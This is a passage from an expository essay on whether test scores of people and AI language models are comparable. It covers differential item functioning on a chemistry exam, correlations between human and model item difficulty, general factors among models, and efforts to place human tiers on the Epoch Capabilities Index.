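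Their counts, added up, support this for the entrance exam but not for chemistry. Across the 1,100 chemistry checks (22 items in 50 runs), the Mantel-Haenszel method raised 28 false alarms and the regression between 31 and 40. On the entrance exam, the Mantel-Haenszel method raised 67 in 2,000 checks, or about 3%. That is around one false alarm per run, too few to explain the 29 items it flagged when the data included the real chatbots. The regression probably flagged fewer items mainly because it had a stricter threshold for effect size.

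They then looked for what the unstable items had in common and found that all had a low item-total correlation, which is the correlation between success on an item and the rest score. Among the students, it was 0.11 for item 5, 0.08 for item 9 and 0.04 for item 10. Test designers usually want at least 0.20. The final method therefore runs the regression and keeps only flagged items that reach 0.20, which removes item 5 from the chemistry list.

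This filter makes sense, since the rest score can't match test-takers well on an item it barely correlates with. But the false alarms may instead have occurred because the items were easy. Items 5 to 10 are the only chemistry items that more than 90% of students solved, and they are also the only items that the regression falsely flagged more than once. In a placebo group of 60, between two and five people would typically get such an item wrong, so one or two extra mistakes can change the result. If easiness is the cause, a filter based on correlation will let some unstable items through. Zeinfeld and colleagues also chose the filter after seeing which items were falsely flagged, so it still needs a trial on a new test.

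### The experts' account

Two chemistry experts, one of whom leads the national team that analyses the final exam each year, studied the flagged chemistry items separately and then agreed on an explanation. They did not do the same for the entrance exam.

| Item | Students | Chatbots | Favours | What the experts thought mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Chatbots | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, where many students think of atoms |
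| 16 | 43% | 92% | Chatbots | Keeping track of amount, volume and concentration as a solution is changed several times |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbots | Applying conservation of mass to the whole system and not only to the metal |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbots | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 5 | 92% | 80% | People | No explanation given |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | People | Reading diagrams of particles that leave things out, such as the solvent |
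| 7 | 97% | 67% | People | Matching the labels A to C to pictures of solutions |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | People | Seeing that a stated molar volume applies only to gases, then a long calculation |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | People | Seeing what "under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | People | No explanation given |

In their view, chatbots do well on questions where formal rules determine the answer, and avoid traps that catch many students. Students do better on questions that depend on diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

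The point about diagrams is plausible, but the one about long calculations is less convincing. Item 16 also requires several dependent steps, yet chatbots did far better on it than students. The researchers had asked for only a list of final answers to the whole test, which may have led some chatbots not to work through the calculations in items 14 and 15. Item 22, the hardest for chatbots, remains unexplained.

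The chemistry experts also knew in advance which group each item favoured, which makes it easy to find a reason, and they didn't look at unflagged items for comparison. Martinková and colleagues describe an earlier study of a science test for American fifth graders in which experts suspected one item of favouring girls. Statistical analysis found no DIF in that item but flagged nine others. A fair test of the chemistry experts' theory would be to have them predict the direction of DIF on items whose results they haven't seen.

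Language is another possible cause. Zeinfeld and colleagues work in Israel and don't state what language the tests were in. If it was Hebrew, some of the chatbots' trouble with subtle wording might be trouble with Hebrew. Language can have a large effect even when only models are tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' results on the same items in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items had significant DIF relative to English, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 Rasch units. The share of items with significant DIF was highest for Swahili and Telugu, at 63%.

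An item can show DIF and still be fair. Martinková and colleagues mention a Czech medical school's entrance exam in which women did better on an item about childhood illnesses, probably because they spend more time with children. The faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Similarly, reading a diagram is part of chemistry, so item 6 may be a good chemistry item. But when somebody uses the total score to compare a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry with a student's, the result depends on how many diagrams the test includes.

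### One hundred and twenty answers from six systems

The regression treats the 120 answer lists as if they came from 120 separate test-takers, but they came from six systems. If a chatbot misreads a diagram, it may do so in all 20 of its runs, and the regression will count this as 20 pieces of evidence. By the formula in the previous section, if runs of the same chatbot were correlated at 0.5, 20 runs would be worth about two independent ones, and all 120 would be worth about a dozen. *Beyond the Score* (2026), which describes bias checks on an American medical board exam, gives a recommended minimum of 200 test-takers in each group.

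The placebo groups can't reveal this problem because they consisted of 60 different people. They show how often the method errs with independent test-takers from one population, not how often it would err with many near-copies of a few test-takers.

Even the number 120 is doubtful. The chatbots' success rates in the chemistry table all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 96, and 15 of the 22 rates couldn't come from 120 answers. So some runs seem to be missing from the table, and the paper doesn't explain why.

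The six systems also don't form a uniform group. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, had already found that chatbots' answer patterns differ from one another as well as from people's. In the newer study, the chatbots' scores form two clusters, one for the older versions and one for the newer. The chatbots' success rate on item 6 was 48%, which could mean that each system answered correctly about half the time, or that the three newer ones usually got it right and the three older ones usually didn't. In the second case, the experts' explanation would describe a weakness that the companies have largely fixed.

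Pooling old and new versions can also create non-uniform DIF. Low-scoring chatbots in this sample are mostly older versions, and high-scoring ones are mostly newer. If the newer versions have improved more on some kinds of item than on others, the regression will show an interaction between group and ability, even if no single chatbot behaves that way. Zeinfeld and colleagues say they also validated their method on the older versions alone, but they don't report which items it flagged there. Separate results for each version would be more informative than the pooled analysis. Newer models have since replaced even the three newer versions.

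### When most items differ

Matching on the rest score is reasonable if most items work alike for both groups. That is hard to believe in this study, because the regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17.

The near-even split between flagged items that favour people and those that favour chatbots does not show that the DIF cancels out in the score, because the method itself tends to produce an even split. When two groups have the same total, any advantage one has on some items must be offset by the other's advantage on the rest. If 15 items were easier for chatbots and seven worked alike for both groups, those seven would seem to favour people, and we would see much the same balance.

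Zeinfeld and colleagues don't report any purification of the matching score. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, advises it when nothing is known about the likely pattern of DIF, though it can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced. On the chemistry test, purification would have had few items to use, because the Mantel-Haenszel method left only items 4, 8, 9, 10 and 20 unflagged. Of these, items 9 and 10 fail the quality filter. Item 20 looks like one of the worst possible anchors, since every chatbot run in the table solved it and only 55% of students did. Oddly, neither method flagged it, possibly because with no wrong answers from chatbots the odds ratio is zero and its logarithm is infinite, and an analysis may discard such values.

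### Leaked items

An item leaks when it gets into a model's training data, with or without its answer. A model that has memorised the answer will succeed whatever its ability, so the item is easier for that model than for a person of equal ability, which is the definition of DIF. DIF statistics can flag such an item, but they can't show whether the model used memory or skill. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that leaks may explain the very high scores of the newer chatbots and could make items falsely appear to favour them. If item 17 had leaked, the experts would have mistaken a memorised answer for a good grasp of conservation of mass.

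Leaks also distort the results for items that have not leaked. Suppose a test has 21 equally hard items, and a model has a 50% chance of solving any item that hasn't leaked. The item we are studying hasn't leaked, but eight of the other 20 have. The model gets those eight right and half of the remaining 12, for a rest score of 14. The analysis then compares it with people who also got 14 out of 20. They have about a 70% chance on the studied item, while the model has a 50% chance. The odds ratio is 2.3, so the analysis puts a sound item in class C as strongly favouring people.

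If every item has leaked to the same extent, the model looks more able overall and no item stands out. So a DIF analysis that flags no items doesn't prove that the test is free of leaks. A better check is to write new items of the same kind, keep them private until the test, and see whether the model's lead over people shrinks on them.

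## Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If a test works the same way for people and AI systems, its difficulty ordering (the ranking of its items from easiest to hardest) should be the same for both, apart from chance. Under the Rasch model, researchers can therefore check a whole test with a single correlation, without anchor items. On the chemistry test in the previous section, that correlation was close to zero, but 22 items and six chatbots provide only limited evidence. Larger studies mostly find a positive but weak correlation.

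### Three meanings of difficulty for a model

Papers on this subject measure at least three different things: how often models answer an item correctly, their confidence in the correct answer, and their estimates of how hard the item is for people. Suppose a model always answers 56 when asked for 7 × 8. Its accuracy on the item is 100%, but if it always picks the most probable answer, it might give 56 a probability of only 60%, which is its confidence. If we ask it how many eight-year-olds would get the item right, its estimate depends on the information it has about children, which has little to do with whether it can multiply.

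Only accuracy is directly relevant to whether we can compare scores, because a score is a count of correct answers. Low confidence suggests that a model might fail a slightly different version of the item. A difficulty rating is a prediction about people, and a model could predict perfectly which items people fail without failing any of them itself.

### Which items models get right

The most direct evidence comes from *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave 21 language models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, four tests with difficulty values from real test-takers. The study treated the models as a class of students, fitted a Rasch model to their answers, and computed the Spearman correlation between the resulting difficulties and the human ones. Separately, it showed each model the items with the correct answers and asked for difficulty ratings.

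| Test | Items | Correlation with human difficulty, from models' answers | Same, from models' ratings (average) | Items that at least 90% of models solved | Same, among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
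| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues write that the models' answers match human difficulty even less well than their ratings do. The averages don't support this, since both are 0.28 across the four tests. The best single rater, GPT-4.1, did average higher, though, at 0.44.

The low correlation on the medical test is partly a ceiling effect. When every model answers every item, an item's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many models solved it. For three-quarters of the medical items, about 500, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so these items share just three difficulty values (19, 20 or 21 models correct). With so many items tied, there is little of a model difficulty ranking to compare with the human one.

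We can work out how much this matters. Suppose people and models agreed perfectly about difficulty, except that a share p of the items, the easiest ones, were all tied for models. The correlation would then be

√(1 − p³)

which is 0.75 for p = 0.756. If the small differences among those items were random noise instead of exact ties, it would be 1 − p³, or 0.57. Both figures are far above 0.13, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

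The last two columns of the table support the same conclusion. Nearly all models solved 70% of the medical items that people find hardest and, by subtraction, about 78% of the rest. If people and models had agreed perfectly on which items were hard, these figures would have been roughly 27% and 100%. So knowing that many medical students get an item wrong helps very little in predicting whether a model will. On the Cambridge test the figures are 22% and 42%, so there is a modest overlap between the items people find hard and those models find hard.

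Estimates based on few models are also noisy. If half of all comparable models could solve an item, the share in a sample of 21 would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* by collecting published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. But they had no human answers to the same items, so they used stand-ins for human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps in the solution.

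Most of the correlations between the stand-ins for human difficulty and difficulty for models were weak, and some changed sign between benchmarks. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a harder set. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for models differs from what people consider hard. That may be true, but the weak correlations aren't much evidence for it, because the stand-ins can't all be good measures of human difficulty. The paper also reports that they don't consistently correlate with one another.

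Some studies find more agreement. *RIDE* (2025) found a Spearman correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of competition maths problems and models' average accuracy, meaning that models tended to do worse on problems that people rated harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which item difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.87 with human ones.

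Even a rank correlation of 0.87 would not be enough to make scores comparable. In the same study, the typical error in an item's difficulty was 1.90 units, on a test whose items ranged only from −2 to 2. Some of this error may just reflect GPT-3.5 being more able than the students. But a rank correlation also doesn't measure the gaps in difficulty between items, which can be much wider for one group than for the other even when both rank the items identically.

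*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, sorted the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and found no single cause. With only three judgments per puzzle, some of the 43 are probably not very hard for people in general, but most are unlikely to be easy.

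### How confident models are

A model's confidence can vary between items that it always gets right, so confidence is less limited by ceiling effects than accuracy is. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,053 multiple-choice items. Of these items, 549 came from American school assessments in reading, history and economics, and 504 came from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English.

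The researchers told each model to reply with only a letter, and recorded the probability it gave to each of the four options. They repeated this with the options in four different orders and averaged the results. Then they adjusted each model's overall confidence to match the human answers as closely as possible. They made this adjustment on the same items they later used for the evaluation, so their results are a best case. Finally, they correlated the probability each model gave to the correct answer with the share of people who got the item right.

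Agreement was highest on the Cambridge items for the lowest of four English levels, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On the school tests, most of the significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history. On some fourth-grade history items, the models' confidence correlated negatively with the success rates expected of an average student, so the models tended to be more confident on items that children found harder.

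The negative correlations come from small sets of items, and the models' probabilities resembled one another much more than they resembled people's answers. A single accident in the choice of items may therefore explain why several models showed the same negative correlation. The overall pattern of modest agreement in reading and unstable agreement elsewhere is more trustworthy.

### How long people and models take

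Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text is a rough measure of effort. Effort varies even among items that a model always solves. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues found that problems on which models write longer reasoning also tend to take people longer to answer.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation for the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 among items within the same task and was 0.97 among the averages of the seven tasks.

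The higher figure shows how a mixed test can inflate agreement. Imagine a test in which half the items are primary school sums and half are olympiad problems. Even if people and models agreed on nothing about which sums are harder, or which olympiad problems are harder, the correlation over the whole test would be about 0.75, because both groups find every olympiad problem harder than every sum. A figure like 0.97 tells us that people and models agree about which *kinds* of task need more effort. It tells us nothing about items of the same kind, which is usually what a benchmark contains. (Broad agreement is not guaranteed either. *HUME* (2025) compared people's and models' performance across 19 combinations of task and language and found a correlation of 0.52.)

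Some of the agreement within tasks could be due to reading time, since long questions take longer for everyone. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length correlated at 0.67 with people's response times, but the length of the models' reasoning was still related to response time after the researchers removed the effect of item length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the finding to dilemmas about which online posts to remove.

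Hu and Wang also tested how two open models from OpenAI responded when sums were made harder in four ways, for instance by adding a third number or requiring a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons the models wrote more on the harder version, just as people take longer on it. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the agreement between people and models isn't due only to the length of the question.

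Dujmović objects that two things, such as birds and cars, may behave alike without working alike. This is a fair objection to claims about shared mechanisms, but it matters less for test scores, because measurement invariance requires only equal chances of success. The bigger problem is that similar effort does not imply similar success, since two test-takers can spend equally long on every item and still fail different ones.

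### Models that imitate or judge students

Some of the highest correlations in this literature come from models that were not trying their best. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 maths items from American national tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. They told ten open models to answer as students at one of four levels, from "Below Basic" to "Advanced", and filled simulated classrooms with up to 300 such students. The best combination of three models matched the real students' success rates with correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in the three grades. (They picked the three models for their performance on the same items, so these figures are probably a little high.)

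Having models play students is useful for people who write tests, but it is not evidence that models and students find the same items hard. When a model plays a weak student, its wrong answers are predictions of which items such a student would get wrong. Playing a role also doesn't always change the answers much. When Li and colleagues told models to act as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

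Imitation results can also be very unstable. Zhou and colleagues had eight model versions each take a 15-item fraction-subtraction test 536 times, to match the number of pupils who had taken it. In the simplest condition, they asked only for the answers a typical student would write. One version of Gemini 3.0 Flash produced the same pattern of right and wrong answers in 98% of its runs. Across the eight versions, the correlation with the pupils' Rasch difficulties ranged from 0.00 to 0.66. With only 15 items, a correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction could easily arise by chance.

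For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.82 when Zhou and colleagues used the share of correct answers and 0.66 when they used Rasch difficulties. These two measures should rank the items identically. The correlations probably differed because an item that every run solves has no finite Rasch difficulty, so the software has to assign it an extreme value. When the prompt instead described which fraction skills each student had mastered, the correlations for the strongest models rose to between 0.83 and 0.90.

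Direct ratings do much worse than imitation in maths. When Acquaye and colleagues asked the models what percentage of students would solve each item, the correlations with the real percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) asked ten models to rate 1,031 items from Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the best prompt for each model, the correlation with the official difficulties ranged only from 0.10 to 0.37. On average, every model rated the items as too easy, and OpenAI's o3 was about three points too low. Giving every item the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any of the ten models.

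Brant and colleagues found that these models were poor judges of students. They never scored the models on the exam, so we can't tell from their study which items the models would have failed. The study therefore doesn't prove that AI and humans find different questions hard, although people sometimes cite results like these as proof.

### Why the orderings might diverge

*Breadth of recall* is probably the most important cause. People find a fact hard if few of them have studied it, but a language model has read far more than any student. Obscure facts may therefore separate strong students from weak ones but do little to separate models. This fits the results on the medical test, where the correlation was lowest and even Llama 2 7B got 71% right, compared with 23% on SAT maths, though leaked items could produce the same result. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may resemble people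 more in reading comprehension than in recalling facts.

*Visual input* is another possible cause. In the Brazilian exam, 62.5% of the maths items included a diagram, table or other visual. Students found these items 0.39 standard deviations easier than the other maths items, while the models rated both kinds as about equally hard. The models in that study and in the one by Säuberli and colleagues received text descriptions of the pictures, so neither study provides much evidence about current models that take images directly.

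*Wording and format* can make an item hard for reasons unrelated to its subject. Säuberli and colleagues shuffled the answer options because models' answers are highly sensitive to their order. People also struggle with wording, especially when reading in a second language, but there is little reason to expect people and models to struggle with the same phrasing.

The evidence on multi-step work is mixed. Extra steps make arithmetic slower for both people and models, and they predict models' failures on GSM8K but not on MATH. A plausible reason is that a long calculation strains a person's memory, while a model that writes out its steps can look back at them. If so, models that answer without writing out their steps should be more like people doing mental arithmetic.

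Finally, many items are hard for people because of common misconceptions. The fraction test includes 4 1/3 − 2 4/3. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller fraction from the larger will calculate 4 − 2 = 2 and 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, and answer 3 instead of 1. The item need not be especially hard for a model without this habit.

Models don't seem to share many of students' habits in choosing wrong answers, even when they imitate students. Acquaye and colleagues found that the simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31% to 47% of items. They put chance at 20% to 25%, but it should be calculated from the wrong options alone, which makes it 25% with five options and 33% with four. The weakest models therefore did little better than guessing. This suggests that models and students can fail for very different reasons even when their success rates are highly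 correlated.

### Whether agreement rises as models improve

On any fixed test, we should expect the measured agreement to rise and then fall as models get stronger. A model that fails or passes almost every question gives hardly any ordering of difficulty to compare with people's. On the Dutch puzzles, for example, Mistral 7B solved 3.5% of those that all three human judgments missed and 8.2% of those that all three got right. The stronger Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% and 46.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the hardest group, so its accuracy on the easiest group can be at most 27.5 points higher.

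It is much less clear whether the underlying agreement changes. Säuberli and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on their correlations. Models' difficulty ratings first improve as the models become more able, then seem to get worse. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama 2 7B's ratings had an average correlation of 0.04 with human difficulty, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for GPT-5. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, likewise found that GPT-4.1 judged the difficulty of 1,443 reading and writing items better than the newer GPT-5.4, which tended to underrate the difficulty of hard items.

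Acquaye and colleagues argue that models that are weaker at maths imitate students better, but their results only partly support this. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B solved about the same share of the items (81% and 83%), but the Llama model's simulated students matched real ones with correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44, while the Gemma model's were above 0.70. The model family seems to matter at least as much as maths ability.

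*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, drew attention to a related problem, large models' failures on easy items. Brant and colleagues still mention such failures in their review of earlier work, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that they are now rare on text-only exams. On each of the four tests, at most 1.3% of the items that people found easiest were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. This check would miss an item that only a few models fail, and the chemistry test shows that diagrams can still cause trouble. But on ordinary written exams, the disagreement now seems to be mostly that models pass items that people find hard.

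There is better evidence that models agree with one another about which questions are hard. Kordi and colleagues tested their difficulty estimates on Qwen3 models, whose answers had not been used to make the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of items to the hardest. So difficulty estimated from older models' answers can apply to at least one newer family, even where it matches human difficulty poorly. To find out whether the newest models are becoming more or less like people in what they find hard, researchers would need items that both groups fail fairly often and enough human answers to measure how hard those items are.

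## Whether people and models can be placed on one ability scale

People and models could disagree about which questions are hard and still draw on the same underlying ability to answer them. In that case, researchers would only have to correct for the differences in difficulty. Researchers usually use factor analysis to find out what a set of tests has in common. They look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between the tests. If a single factor produces everything the tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers observe only the correlations between tests and estimate the loadings from them. If vocabulary tests correlate strongly with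 one another but hardly at all with arithmetic tests, one factor isn't enough, and researchers add a second.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor.

### A general factor among language models

Language models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models, starting from a theory of human cognitive abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that they used twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73 between them. If every pair of tests had exactly this correlation, one factor would account for 73% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the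 variation in 156 models' scores on ten well-known benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on that factor.

In an older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their statistical model fitted the data less well than social scientists normally require, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Comprehension also correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A general factor could explain these correlations, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

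### Why two general factors need not be the same

The correlations can't show that people and models have the same general ability, because they don't depend on the groups' averages. Within each group, a correlation depends only on how members score relative to the group's own average on each test. In the earlier example with three items, item 1 was easiest for people and hardest for AI systems. Yet if the members of each group differed in ability, a single factor would explain the answers perfectly in both groups, with the same loadings, so the analysis would not reveal that the difficulties were reversed.

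A factor also describes whatever makes the members of one group differ. Suppose we test children aged 5 to 12 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed. The scores will correlate because older children do better on all three, so the general factor will mostly reflect age. Among adults of the same age, we would hardly expect vocabulary to predict running speed. Language models differ a little like children of different ages, because some are much larger or had more and better training data, which helps on most tests.

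The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found correlates at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If size affects the tests only through this factor, two typical tests would still correlate at about 0.63 among models of equal size. So size alone doesn't explain the factor, but better training could also raise all the scores together. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether they have found signs of general intelligence or of achievement.

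To find out whether the factor is the same, researchers need to give people and models the same items. They can then check whether the loadings match, and after that the intercepts, which set how hard each item is. (Matching loadings alone would establish only the metric level of invariance.)

### What happened with personality questionnaires

Researchers have made such comparisons for personality questionnaires, and invariance did not hold. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models' answers to a 50-item questionnaire did not reproduce the five factors that psychologists find in people's answers. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared people with three language models on two other questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar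 traits in models, and that models may not have these traits.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a test of three AI models in which the five-factor model of personality fitted very badly even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to a set of items vary together, but it doesn't show why they do. If some models gave flattering answers to every question and others did not, alpha would be high even if no item measured the intended trait. Similarly, an ability benchmark can have a high alpha because newer models do better on all its questions, but that alpha tells us little about whether the benchmark measures the same thing in people.

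The failure on personality tests may not extend to ability tests, because a chemistry question has a correct answer, and a model that gives it has done the task.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Some researchers have tried to put people and models on one scale without addressing invariance. Most of this work builds on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined index mentioned earlier, which itself includes only AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method applies the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items.

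A model's capability takes the place of a test-taker's ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which works like a test item's discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points on the index to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

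The index can compare models that never took the same benchmark. In this invented example, all three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | |
| Model B | | 73% | 50% |
| Model C | | | 73% |

A score of 27% means that a model is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, and 73% means that it is 10 points above. Model A is therefore 10 points below benchmark Y, and model B is 10 points above it, so B is 20 points ahead of A. B's ability equals the difficulty of benchmark Z, and model C is 10 points above Z. C is therefore 30 points ahead of A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common.

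Each link in this chain assumes that a benchmark is equally hard for every model that took it. If B's developer had trained it specially for Y, B would be placed too high on the scale. Z would then look harder than it is, and C more capable than it is, even if C had received no special training. Real data have several overlapping chains, and a computer finds the values that best fit them all. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

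As with the Rasch model, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This only sets the units. It does not show that any benchmark works the same way for different test-takers, the way an anchor item is supposed to.

The assumption of a single capability works fairly well for models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires them to work from images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, which its author named "Claudiness", on which models score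 highly if they are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

The method uses average benchmark scores instead of answers to individual items, so it can't detect when two groups tie on a benchmark by solving different questions. This further limitation matters more once people are included. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering each half as a separate benchmark would make the same questions count about twice as much.

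Epoch AI says that a value on the index means nothing by itself and is useful only for comparing models. Readers therefore can't tell from a score of 150 how a model's ability compares with a person's.

### People on the same axis

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, tried to fill this gap in 2026. It sorted published human scores into tiers and treated each tier as another model in the data. It obtained the following capabilities on the original scale of Ho and colleagues.

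| Human tier | Estimated capability | Comparable models in the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | |

By this measure, the best models passed Average Humans in late 2022, Skilled Generalists in early 2024 and Domain Experts in 2025. Extending the trend in a straight line puts them at the level of Top Performers in October 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

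The Lab got this order only by leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and abstract puzzles that people find easy. When it kept all 38, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but count as difficult on the index because models did badly on them. The experts had taken hard science tests. When the Lab filled in some of the missing scores with its own estimates, most of the expert tiers moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human was still too high.

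The Lab suspected that the remaining problem was missing data. More data would probably put the human tiers in the right order, but it couldn't fix the comparison with models. In the Lab's data, graduates in science and engineering scored 98% on ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people with or working towards PhDs in other fields scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, scoring high on GPQA and low on ARC-AGI. On a single axis, doing better than a model on ARC-AGI means having more capability than the model, and doing worse on GPQA means having less, so no choice of difficulties and slopes can fit both results.

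Epoch AI's current values for ARC-AGI show how large the distortion could be. With those values, an average person, who scores 77%, would be at about 151 on the index, just above GPT-5, and the graduates would be at about 164, level with Claude Fable 5.1. But based on GPQA scores, people as well educated as those graduates would be near the bottom of the scale.

Leaving out eight benchmarks removes the contradiction but also affects the result, much as dropping item 1 from the three-item test put AI systems ahead because people found that item easy. The Lab acknowledges this and limits its claims to technical and scientific benchmarks. Within that domain, the comparison reasonably summarizes who scores higher. Models would have "passed" each tier later if the domain had included abstract puzzles.

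The forecast for Top Performers also rests on only two scores, both 90%. One is the top human player's score on GeoBench, and the other is the score of a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of competition problems. Leading models already score above 90% on those problems, so the tier's high position presumably comes from GeoBench. If so, the October 2027 date is largely a forecast of when models will match one very good player at locating photographs.

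### Four axes instead of one

In late August 2026 the Lab finished a second study, which gave each test-taker four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark became

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + k₃a₃ + k₄a₄ − b)))

Here g is the score from guessing, b sets the difficulty, a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, and k₁ to k₄ determine how much each ability counts on that benchmark. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them.

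This removes the contradiction between ARC-AGI and GPQA. Suppose a puzzle benchmark depends only on the first ability and a science benchmark only on the second, both with k = 1, b = 0 and no guessing. A person with abilities of 2 and −2 would score 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the science. A model with abilities of −1 and 2 would score 27% and 88%. Each leads on one benchmark, and the Lab no longer has to leave any benchmarks out.

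The Lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depended most purely on it. *Fluid Intelligence* covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. *Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning* includes GPQA and questions about hazardous chemistry and biology. *Agentic Capabilities* covers long practical tasks, and *Legacy QA* consists mainly of older question-answering benchmarks. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than one axis did, which is good evidence that a single number isn't enough.

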